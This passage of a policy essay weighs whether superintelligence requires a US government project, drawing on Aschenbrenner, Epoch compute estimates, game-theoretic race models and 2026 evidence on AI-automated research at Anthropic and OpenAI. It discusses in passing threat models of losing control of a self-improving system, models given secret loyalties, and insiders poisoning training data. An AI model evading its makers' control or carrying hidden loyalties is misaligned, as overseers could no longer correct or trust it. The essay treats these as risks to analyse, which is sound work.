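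This reading fits the events of 21 May poorly, because a government that had recognised the importance of superintelligence would be unlikely to drop a voluntary testing scheme after one telephone call. It also fits poorly with the September accord, which leaves safety to the companies, although their own chief executives were calling for restraint at the time. The larger difficulty is that Aschenbrenner's Project exists to build superintelligence, whereas the government's strongest action of 2026 took a finished model away from its users. No official has merged laboratories, moved researchers to a secure site or ordered a training run. The Project is not yet overdue, but Aschenbrenner can't count the June ban as its beginning.

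The other reading is that companies still control development. They decide what to train and fund the training themselves, and the accord and the testing agreements last only as long as the companies cooperate. This reading explains the cancelled order, the mild text that replaced it, and the Pentagon's continued need for a supplier it had blacklisted.

The view that companies are in full charge does not explain the events of June well, because such companies would not lose their best product for 18 days over a letter or hold back a launch because officials asked. Both models came back, so the episode could be an aberration, but Lutnick kept the power to repeat it, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public has to take that seriously. Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have hindered Anthropic's listing. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers drew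 a similar lesson about their own dependence and called Washington's power a "kill switch".

The evidence fits a division of control better than either reading. The government can now block the sale of a frontier model, and companies act as though it might, but it does not decide what they build. A drug regulator has similar power, except that it works under published rules and has to give reasons. Soft nationalisation would require the government to direct research, which is the step missing from the table.

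The Center for AI Safety's newsletter argues that a government willing to block models for their hacking ability could also forbid companies from fully automating AI development. Export controls would be poorly suited to this, because a company whose American staff automate their research in the United States has not obviously exported anything. The president would need a new statute or a much broader reading of an old one, such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets him direct private industry for national defence.

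## Does superintelligence require a government project?

By the end of 2026 the US government could keep a frontier model off the market, but companies still decided what to train. Aschenbrenner and others doubt that this arrangement can last until superintelligence. They might mean that private firms couldn't get the money, chips or electricity to build superintelligence, or that firms could build it but would be unfit to look after it. Superintelligence requires a national security stage only if firms can't build it alone, but most of the well-known arguments are about whether firms could look after it.

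### Why Aschenbrenner wants the state in charge

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner gives four reasons for a government project: espionage, command, safety and international rivalry.

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, in effect has a complete copy of the model. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company can't protect them once Chinese intelligence makes stealing them its top priority. Protecting them would require vetting and constantly monitoring researchers, moving them into secure rooms and guarding the data centres. He thinks the need for this security is almost enough on its own to justify a government project.

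He also worries about who would command superintelligence. He expects it to be the most powerful military weapon, at least at first, and thinks a chief executive who controlled it could overthrow the government. He notes that the American armed forces could already seize power, but laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained them, and companies have no comparable restraints. Companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", he writes, apparently referring to OpenAI, where the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and he returned within days.

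On safety, he imagines a moment when tests of the newest model are ambiguous and intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights. Someone has to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. Competing companies might all be afraid to wait, whereas a single project could use part of its lead for safety work. He thinks regulation would be too slow for a situation that changes every week, though he isn't confident that a government would decide well either.

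His last reason is rivalry between states, which calls for agreements that only governments can make and enforce. He wants the United States to pool resources with close allies, as Roosevelt and Churchill did for nuclear weapons in the secret Quebec Agreement. Other countries, including non-democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

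These are reasons for a state to manage superintelligence, but none of them shows that a state must build it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, comes closer to showing that with a version of the espionage argument. In its scenario, an American company nears superintelligence, Chinese agents copy what they need and quietly sabotage the company's further work, and Beijing gives the stolen technology to Chinese companies to finish. The American company would fail because it lacked the state's protection, even if it had all the money and researchers it needed.

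Protecting AI projects doesn't require merging them, though. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research organisation Forethought, points out that the US government could provide strong security to several companies. The government could also set high security standards and leave the companies to meet them, which they might do because so much money is at stake.

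### What a national project could buy

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a July report for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated the largest training run that a national project could manage by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool the private sector's chips and spend about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They neither recommended nor predicted such a project.

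The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo at 0.8%, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho used the Apollo figure for three years in a row, so theirs is really an estimate for a project twice as expensive as its namesake. They assumed that 80% of the money buys hardware and that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year. Three years of purchases then equal this much hardware at the first year's prices:

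0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) ≈ $779 billion

Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second at 16-bit precision, or twice as many at the coarser 8-bit precision. In training, chips achieve about 40% of their peak speed. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the total is:

$779 billion × 4.4 × 10¹⁰ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

At the Manhattan Project's own share of GDP, the result would be half that.

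Berg and Ho also approached the question from the supply of chips. They extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American companies, which gave about 27 million H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and a newer chip that does twice as much work counts as two. They put the resulting run at 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so with the same 40% the sum comes out lower:

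27 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP

To reach 3 × 10²⁹, the chips would have to run at nearly two-thirds of their peak. Berg and Ho emphasise the middle estimate, 2 × 10²⁹, which is about 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote and almost 10,000 times GPT-4's.

The electricity estimate is shakier. Berg and Ho put the need at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. A server with eight H100s requires 10,200 watts, or 1,275 per chip, and they add 10% for cooling and other overheads. Their figure only works out if they also apply the 40% to power:

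27 million × 1,275 watts × 1.1 × 0.4 ≈ 15 gigawatts

Newer chips do more work per watt, which roughly halves this to 7.4 gigawatts. But a chip that achieves 40% of its peak arithmetic usually draws much more than 40% of its peak power. Assuming full power draw gives about 18 gigawatts, so the true need probably lies between the two.

Berg and Ho conclude that electricity would not hold the project back. Power companies planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to claim priority. That capacity would be enough if the project needed 7.4 gigawatts, but not if it needed 18.

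Most of the 27 million chips would exist without a government project, since Berg and Ho extrapolated that number from what companies already buy. The state would mainly put the chips under one organisation. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would multiply the computing power available to the largest project by four or five, bringing the schedule forward by about a year. A fully backed project would gain about two years. By the same arithmetic, a company with a quarter of the chips could do a training run of almost 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP if it used them for nothing else for 100 days.

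Private spending has since overtaken the $244 billion annual budget assumed for the government project. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest about three times that amount in 2026, and even if only 70% of it went to AI, their AI spending would be about twice the project's budget. The US government couldn't outbid the companies, so it would have to requisition their chips. Those chips would then stop serving the customers whose payments help finance new ones.

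On these figures, a state could carry out a very large training run a year or two before a company could. The state would be necessary only if the final step cost more than investors would risk. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster for 2030 might cost that much, since its price is about what the big cloud companies together may invest in 2027. He estimated that far less would be enough for AGI, but he gives no such estimate for superintelligence.

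Berg and Ho caution that a war over Taiwan might lead a government to start a crash project but could also cut off the supply of chips. They add that developers need smaller trial runs before a very large one, and those take time whatever the budget. GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected, partly for that reason.

### Money and roadmaps

Computing power is useful only if researchers know what to do with it. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) examines when a Manhattan-style project would speed up the arrival of AGI.

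Levin and Maas use the atomic bomb as their example. They doubt that the US government would have had a bomb by 1935 if it had spent 4% of GDP, or even 40%, on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932. The basic science was immature, and nobody had yet divided the problem into parts that engineers could work on, such as separating isotopes or shaping explosive lenses. Officials in 1932 would not have known where to put the money, as officials in 1942 did.

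Levin and Maas describe this difference in terms of a problem's "surface area", the number of people who can usefully work on it at once. Once the surface area is large enough for a huge budget to cut a decade or more of work to a few years, the field has reached what they call the runway. In 2020 they thought AI was probably approaching the runway but had not reached it, though they allowed that it might have if the only remaining step was to make existing models much larger. They also considered that AI might never have a runway, because one unpredictable discovery that was cheap to apply would suddenly complete the work.

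A state can misjudge its position, as Levin and Maas think DARPA did when it began its Strategic Computing Initiative with only a primitive idea of what general intelligence would require.

They propose six signs that a field has reached the runway. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the end of 2026.

| Sign | What it would mean | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmapped sub-problems | Researchers can list the separate problems that add up to AGI | Partly: forecasters have lists but disagree about what AGI requires |
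| Known production function | They can predict what more chips, data or time will yield | Partly: the trends predict test scores better than useful research |
| Capital intensity | Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights | Largely |
| Parallelism | Several approaches can get round each obstacle | Largely: developers have gained from longer reasoning as well as larger training runs |
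| Fast feedback | Researchers learn quickly whether an idea works | Fast for software, slow for the largest training runs |
| Behaviour of key actors | Funding or government policy changes abruptly | Yes for companies, unclear for governments |

The last sign has changed the most since 2020. At the time, Levin and Maas took comfort that no AI laboratory had even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development. Anthropic alone has now raised about $141 billion. By their reasoning, investors who provide that much money must think researchers know how to use it.

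But an investor might also fund a data centre to serve customers, without believing in any roadmap to AGI. That reason hardly existed in 2020, but AI products now earn tens of billions of dollars a year. The government's behaviour is just as ambiguous. A secret request for $9 billion of chips looks like the opaque funding that Levin and Maas said to watch for, but the intelligence agencies wanted the chips mainly to run existing models.

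The condition holds for the part of the problem that more computing solves, but nobody has shown that more computing solves all of it. Either way, the claim that superintelligence depends on the state has little support. Companies already outspend the Manhattan Project and can follow the roadmap if it is complete. If an idea is missing, more public money won't necessarily produce it.

Levin and Maas assumed that a sprint would cost more than private funders could afford. They pictured a budget of about $80 billion a year, 10 to 100 times larger than projects that existed at the time. A project with ten times Amazon's capital spending would now cost $2.2 trillion a year, or about 7% of American GDP, compared with 0.4% for the Manhattan Project at its peak.

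### The calls for a project

The best-known official call for a government project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. On 19 November 2024 it published 32 recommendations, and the top one was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk. The Commission defined AGI as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

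One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. The proposal fit the political climate in Washington, where Axios found bipartisan support for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating AI companies. A freelance journalist objected in The Obsolete Newsletter that the Commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

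A year later, in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), the Commission asked Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" goal for 2030. It also wanted Chinese customers to rent access to the most advanced American chips instead of buying them. Its recommendation on advanced technology competition with China is in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether it renews the call for an AGI project.

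Harris and Harris spent a year studying how a national project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces soldiers. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Data centres depend on Chinese components that could hide means of spying or sabotage, and many of the laboratories' researchers are Chinese nationals whom Beijing could pressure through their families. In their view, the United States has no lead until it secures the laboratories, because China may learn of an American breakthrough before the American government does.

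They want the government to plan a new data centre with security built in from the start, and to have a chain of command modelled on the one for nuclear weapons. They say the project would also need an "offramp", a way to pass the benefits on to ordinary Americans.

Much of the report's evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and parts of it are redacted, so readers have to take the most alarming claims on trust. The report also leaves open whether the government should nationalise the laboratories or put them under contract, and it describes many of its measures as worth taking even without a national project. It is therefore stronger evidence for public spending on security than for The Project.

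### Would a rival let it finish?

Hendrycks and colleagues think a project of this kind would provoke the attack that Aschenbrenner wants it to withstand. They picture a compound in the American desert, easily visible to satellites, whose declared aim is a lasting monopoly on power. The resulting system would endanger China whether the Americans controlled it or lost control of it. Chinese agents could pay or blackmail insiders to corrupt the training data, then hack the chips' cooling systems or nearby power plants. As a last resort, China could fire missiles at the data centre. Burying the site would take three to five times as long as a normal build and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

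They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe the AI superpowers are already in this standoff and that it may postpone superintelligence.

Not everyone agrees that the standoff would be stable. In April 2025, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites his response, warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

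The sabotage argument also applies to companies. If China would attack a government project because it feared superintelligence, it would have the same reason to attack a company that came equally close, and a private data centre is no harder to hit than a public one. A government project adds a declared national purpose and, if it pools the chips, a single target. Harris and Harris want the project to disrupt rival projects from the start, which would make that purpose even more explicit.

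### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Levin and Maas expected states to face a prisoner's dilemma once AGI seemed within reach, in which each state would be better off racing whatever the other did. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the usual reasons for a race but argue that they lead to a different game.

Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. According to Katzke and Futerman, the first assumption requires this advantage to come too suddenly for a rival to keep pace and to defeat the rival's ability to strike back with nuclear weapons. Otherwise the rival could catch up or continue to deter an attack.

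On this argument, three dangers follow if the assumptions are true. First, rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might strike before it was finished. A limited strike on data centres, perhaps by cyberattack or with conventional weapons, could look safer to Beijing than permanent defeat. Second, the makers could lose control, because a system that could overpower a nuclear state could also overpower them, and its advantage would be decisive only if its abilities grew very fast. Third, whoever directed the system would hold more power at home than a democracy could check.

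Together, these dangers make racing alone worse for a state than holding back along with its rival. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. The table compares the two games, ranking each state's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| The state races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
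| The state holds back and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing always scores one point more. In the trust dilemma, the best choice depends on how likely the state thinks its rival is to race. If that probability is p, the expected value of holding back is 4(1 − p) + p and that of racing is 3(1 − p) + 2p, so the state should hold back as long as p is less than one half. The exact threshold depends on these illustrative numbers, but any trust dilemma has one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

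The conclusion depends on how leaders rank the top two outcomes. A president who thought superintelligence would be easy to control and that China would not strike would prefer to race alone, and would again face the prisoner's dilemma.

States can only trust a moratorium on superintelligence if they can check that others comply. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a moratorium as ineffective for this reason. Katzke and Futerman answer that inspectors could readily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, since it would stand apart from the rest of the economy. Their argument is more plausible for a separate state project. Companies now train frontier models on the same kinds of chips that serve their customers, often in data centres owned by the same companies. Inspection becomes harder as the pursuit of superintelligence overlaps more with commercial development.

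### What would winning mean?

Some critics doubt that reaching AGI first would end the race. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen supposes that the United States reaches AGI a year or two ahead of China. Every other country would then know that AGI is possible, have some idea how to build it and have an urgent reason to try. Branwen asks what the United States would do with its lead. It could hack Chinese laboratories, bomb them, share the technology or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up, but he doubts that advocates of racing have chosen any of these.

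He draws a parallel with the Manhattan Project, which began as a race against Hitler but whose leaders carried on after it became clear that Germany had no serious rival project. American success then guaranteed that the Soviet Union would want its own bomb.

Aschenbrenner wants the winner of the race to superintelligence to use its lead to build defences and enforce a nonproliferation regime. Branwen asks who would carry out this plan, and why anyone should expect a government to follow it instead of some easier stopgap. Harris and Harris propose stabilising the situation with AI-powered "denial capabilities", but they redacted the passage that explains what these are.

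Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, questions whether AI is a race at all. No country came to dominate the world by inventing electric power, the car or the computer. Other countries copied each one, and the balance of power stayed much the same. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, in that a country two years behind would have a somewhat worse version.

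He makes an exception for a very fast intelligence explosion, in which a six-month lead might become insurmountable overnight. But he argues that the winner would then probably lose control of the system, because nobody would have time to check whether it still did what its makers wanted. People who expect an explosion therefore have a strong reason to worry about safety first, while those who say AI is an ordinary technology have no reason to race.

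There is a case between his two, in which ability improves smoothly on average but still crosses a threshold in one field, as Anthropic's Mythos did in hacking. A lead of a few months could then matter to militaries and intelligence agencies without letting anyone dominate the world. That would be a good reason for governments to secure the laboratories and buy access to their models, but not to merge them.

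### One project or several

A government could still merge the companies for management reasons, and Forethought has studied that option more closely than anyone else. Its researchers think a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, though they call this a very uncertain guess.

Merging American companies' AI efforts into a single project would end the racing between them, but China might respond by merging its own efforts and speeding up. A single project would have fewer entry points to defend and better access to government security, but it would also attract earlier and more determined attacks. Forethought's main objection is that it would concentrate power. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice if somebody gave a model secret loyalties. Rules could require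 the project to sell access or accept oversight, but a project that powerful might ignore them.

They also reject the view that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs reduce the number of developers, but the market has room for a second developer as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. Governments could stop the leader from pulling too far ahead by making it sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. Forethought later explored a project shared by several governments in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), published as work in progress that it doesn't plan to continue.

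### The historical order

Aschenbrenner forecasts that a government project will follow commercial AI, but in his own precedents the government paid before there was a market. The US government harnessed the nuclear chain reaction and reserved the weapons for itself before private companies built power stations in the 1960s and 1970s. It also spent more on developing the B-29 bomber than on the atomic bomb, and Boeing's jet bombers came before its 707 airliner. AI companies, by contrast, had hundreds of millions of users before any government considered a project of its own.

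Governments paid for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because nobody could sell the results. Levin and Maas put its cost at about $475 million a year over ten years of construction. That was far less than the research budgets of the largest companies, so price alone doesn't explain why the state had to go first. The atomic bomb had no private customers either. Frontier AI has private customers, so one condition that made the state necessary in those cases is missing.

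In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan compared AI with nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber weapons and biotechnology, and expected it to be as transformative for national security as any of them. But they noted that much of the recent progress in AI had come from companies and universities. One lesson they drew from the older technologies is that governments have to promote and restrain commercial activity at the same time.

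Of these cases, biotechnology fits the race story least. According to Allen and Chan, the United States developed biological weapons aggressively at first, but gave them up when they became cheaper and simpler to make, which threatened to help weaker enemies more than the United States. Superintelligence might also become cheap to copy, especially if thieves can take the weights. A government that reached the same conclusion about superintelligence would step in to stop the work, and companies could have done all of the research until then.

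## Has the move towards superintelligence begun inside commercial companies?

If superintelligence doesn't require a government project, companies could start on it while the state is still buying and testing their products. They would most likely start by using AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much of that research their models already do. These figures are evidence about a possible cause of superintelligence, but no test yet shows that any system is superintelligent, meaning better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

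### A loop that fades and a loop that grows

Forecasters call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI). Some writers use the term only for an AI that designs its successor without human help, but the loop can also include people.

Such a loop does not have to speed up, because good ideas become harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort.

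Suppose a company takes a year to double the efficiency of its algorithms. The next doubling requires an improvement twice as large. If the better AI makes research twice as productive, the second doubling also takes a year. The table shows what happens when the AI helps less than that, exactly that much, or more.

| Gain in research output from each doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
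|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2.8 times | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

In the first row, progress continues but slows down. In the last row, the time between doublings shrinks so quickly that, in theory, an unlimited number of doublings fits into about 41 months. A real company would reach some limit first, such as the supply of chips.

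Economists describe the gain with an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The three rows have elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call anything above 1 a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI would keep speeding up progress even if the company stopped adding researchers and chips.

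They also roughly estimated where AI companies stand. Algorithmic efficiency and the research effort behind it have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling efficiency has taken about twice the effort. Each doubling of efficiency also adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest about 9%, so doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half.

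Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" but seem to be strengthening. The 9% is the least reliable number in the calculation because it comes from engineers' own reports. It is also an average over a period when working habits changed quickly. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

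Even a strong loop might improve only some abilities. AI learns fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a piece of code run faster, and those tasks are a large part of AI research. A company could then have models that are very good at optimising models but not much better than before at law or medicine. The loop could also run out of easy gains. If training involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them, even cutting that one's computing to zero would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and his co-authors call the result a growth spurt.

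*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a second model, which adds the delay before an improvement in AI speeds up research. A company that needs six months to train and test a model before its staff can use it will improve its AI slowly, however much each model helps.

The commercial loop, in which sales pay for the next models, runs alongside the research loop. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. If the commercial loop matters as much as the research loop, the commercial stage has to continue while the next stage begins, because sales pay for the next stage.

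### What the companies measure

Anthropic's index gives the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising. Anthropic put that share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August.

The rise is steep, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the shares measured working time and Claude finished its 26% instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, as Claude produced more code, people's time to review it had already become the constraint at Anthropic.

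OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher. According to Fortune (2026), this system could set its own research questions.

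By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The ratio had been below one until June. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends a day on a dead end still adds a day to the total.

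However, OpenAI also reported that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the increase can't be due to the agents alone.

Anthropic's most quoted figure is that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Readers of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, debated what this implies. If coding once took half of an engineer's time and every line needed a fixed amount of other work, output could at most double, however fast the coding became. An eightfold rise therefore means that the other work per line has shrunk, or that much of the new code is code nobody would have bothered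 to write before. Demirer and his co-authors found something like the second explanation among GitHub developers.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence from outside the companies is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's benchmark scores, computing, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

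On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, model scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though they think other factors mattered more in late 2025. If 80% of the increase in pace is simply assigned to AI assistance, that alone would make scores rise about 1.7 times as fast as before.

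METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But people still direct the research, and most of the gain comes from using AI as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply, in which he notes METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

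In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and loose questions. Even if the poll figure is accurate, a twelvefold gain for each person and a twofold gain for the company would mean that much of the individual speed-up doesn't carry over to the company.

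Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where a narrow acceleration would show up first.

Outsiders can't settle these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that describing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He may be right, but the public has to take METR's word on the most important points.

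Anthropic's earlier analysis found no sustained doubling of its own pace. METR's newer figure is very close to a doubling and covers a full year, so I would give it more weight, subject to the caveat about method.

 

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe. The review also finds it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

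Cunningham, the September paper's lead author, also works at METR. The two results are compatible. A company can double its pace by running many more AI agents on many more chips, but that acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue with the number of chips fixed, which METR's measurement doesn't test.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the part of research that benchmarks leave out. They gave an agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The two papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

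The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but rejected them based on small or synthetic datasets. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half of their budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

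Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who regard AI as a normal technology, were among the experimenters, though they released material for others to judge. Anthropic's internal models have also since surpassed the ones the agents used. Still, the failures match OpenAI's data on planning and intervention. Agents in mid-2026 could carry out research that someone else had designed, but they were poor at judging whether it was worth continuing.

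Companies have begun to automate AI research but have not handed it over to AI systems. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* makes the same distinction, noting that no AI system has yet developed its successor on its own.

### A steeper curve or a break?

METR's task lengths and the Epoch Capabilities Index have both tracked AI progress over several years. The METR figures below are for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time, not 80%.

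| Model | Date | METR time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | | 167 |

Epoch AI's index rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, 12 between o1 and GPT-5, and 16 between GPT-5 and Astra. Epoch AI dates the main change in pace to April 2024 and finds a fairly steady rise of 14 to 15 points a year since. The move to longer reasoning later that year may explain some of the faster pace, separately from any help from automated AI researchers.

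METR's time horizons also grew faster. They have doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but doubled every 89 days from 2024 to the start of 2026. Later estimates by other groups are closer to four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as saying that Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks, and METR regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable. The measure therefore became unreliable just as the companies began to report large gains from automated research.

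Neither series shows a clear break, but both leave out models that companies have not released. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these internal models continue the faster trend and raise the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. He argues that this rules out an explanation the public models alone would allow, in which progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. A company could therefore be well into a new phase of development while its products appear to be improving at the usual rate.

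### Gradual and abrupt takeoff

In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse but already useful enough to change the world. He proposed testing whether takeoff is gradual by whether the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

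Christiano's best-known critic is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky points to human evolution, in which a brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's gave people far greater abilities. He also compares AI to a nuclear pile, which does little until a small addition takes it past the critical point. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful at every step, so they are less likely to miss a large gain.

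On the gradual view, AI earns enormous sums and alarms governments well before superintelligence, and the commercial, national security and superintelligence stages overlap. On the abrupt view, the superintelligence stage is sharply separate from the others and may begin inside one company with little warning. The government project that Aschenbrenner expects fits gradual progress followed by a fast finish, because officials would need enough warning to act and the contest would have to be short enough for a lead to matter.

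The companies' sales and the steady rise in test scores fit Christiano's account better so far. But the nuclear comparison still has some merit, because a loop can pass its critical point without a visible jump. In the earlier example, the doublings take 12, 12.9 and 13.8 months at an elasticity of 0.9, so progress slows, and 12, 11.2 and 10.4 months at 1.1, so it speeds up. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from a year or two of noisy benchmark scores.

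If superintelligence is close, though, the transition would be abrupt by Christiano's economic test. The world economy grows around 3% a year, and doubling in four years requires about 19%. If superintelligence arrived in 2028 and transformed the economy at once, the economy would not have time for a four-year doubling first. People outside the companies would experience an abrupt change, even though AI systems' test scores had climbed smoothly.

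### Next year or mid-century

Experts' estimates of when superintelligence will arrive now differ by more than twenty years. In a November report for Defense One, *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) wrote that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. That is the early end of their range, and it depends on the research loop speeding up. According to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, Christiano now calls the risk of losing control of AI within three years high, so a gradual takeoff can evidently also happen soon.

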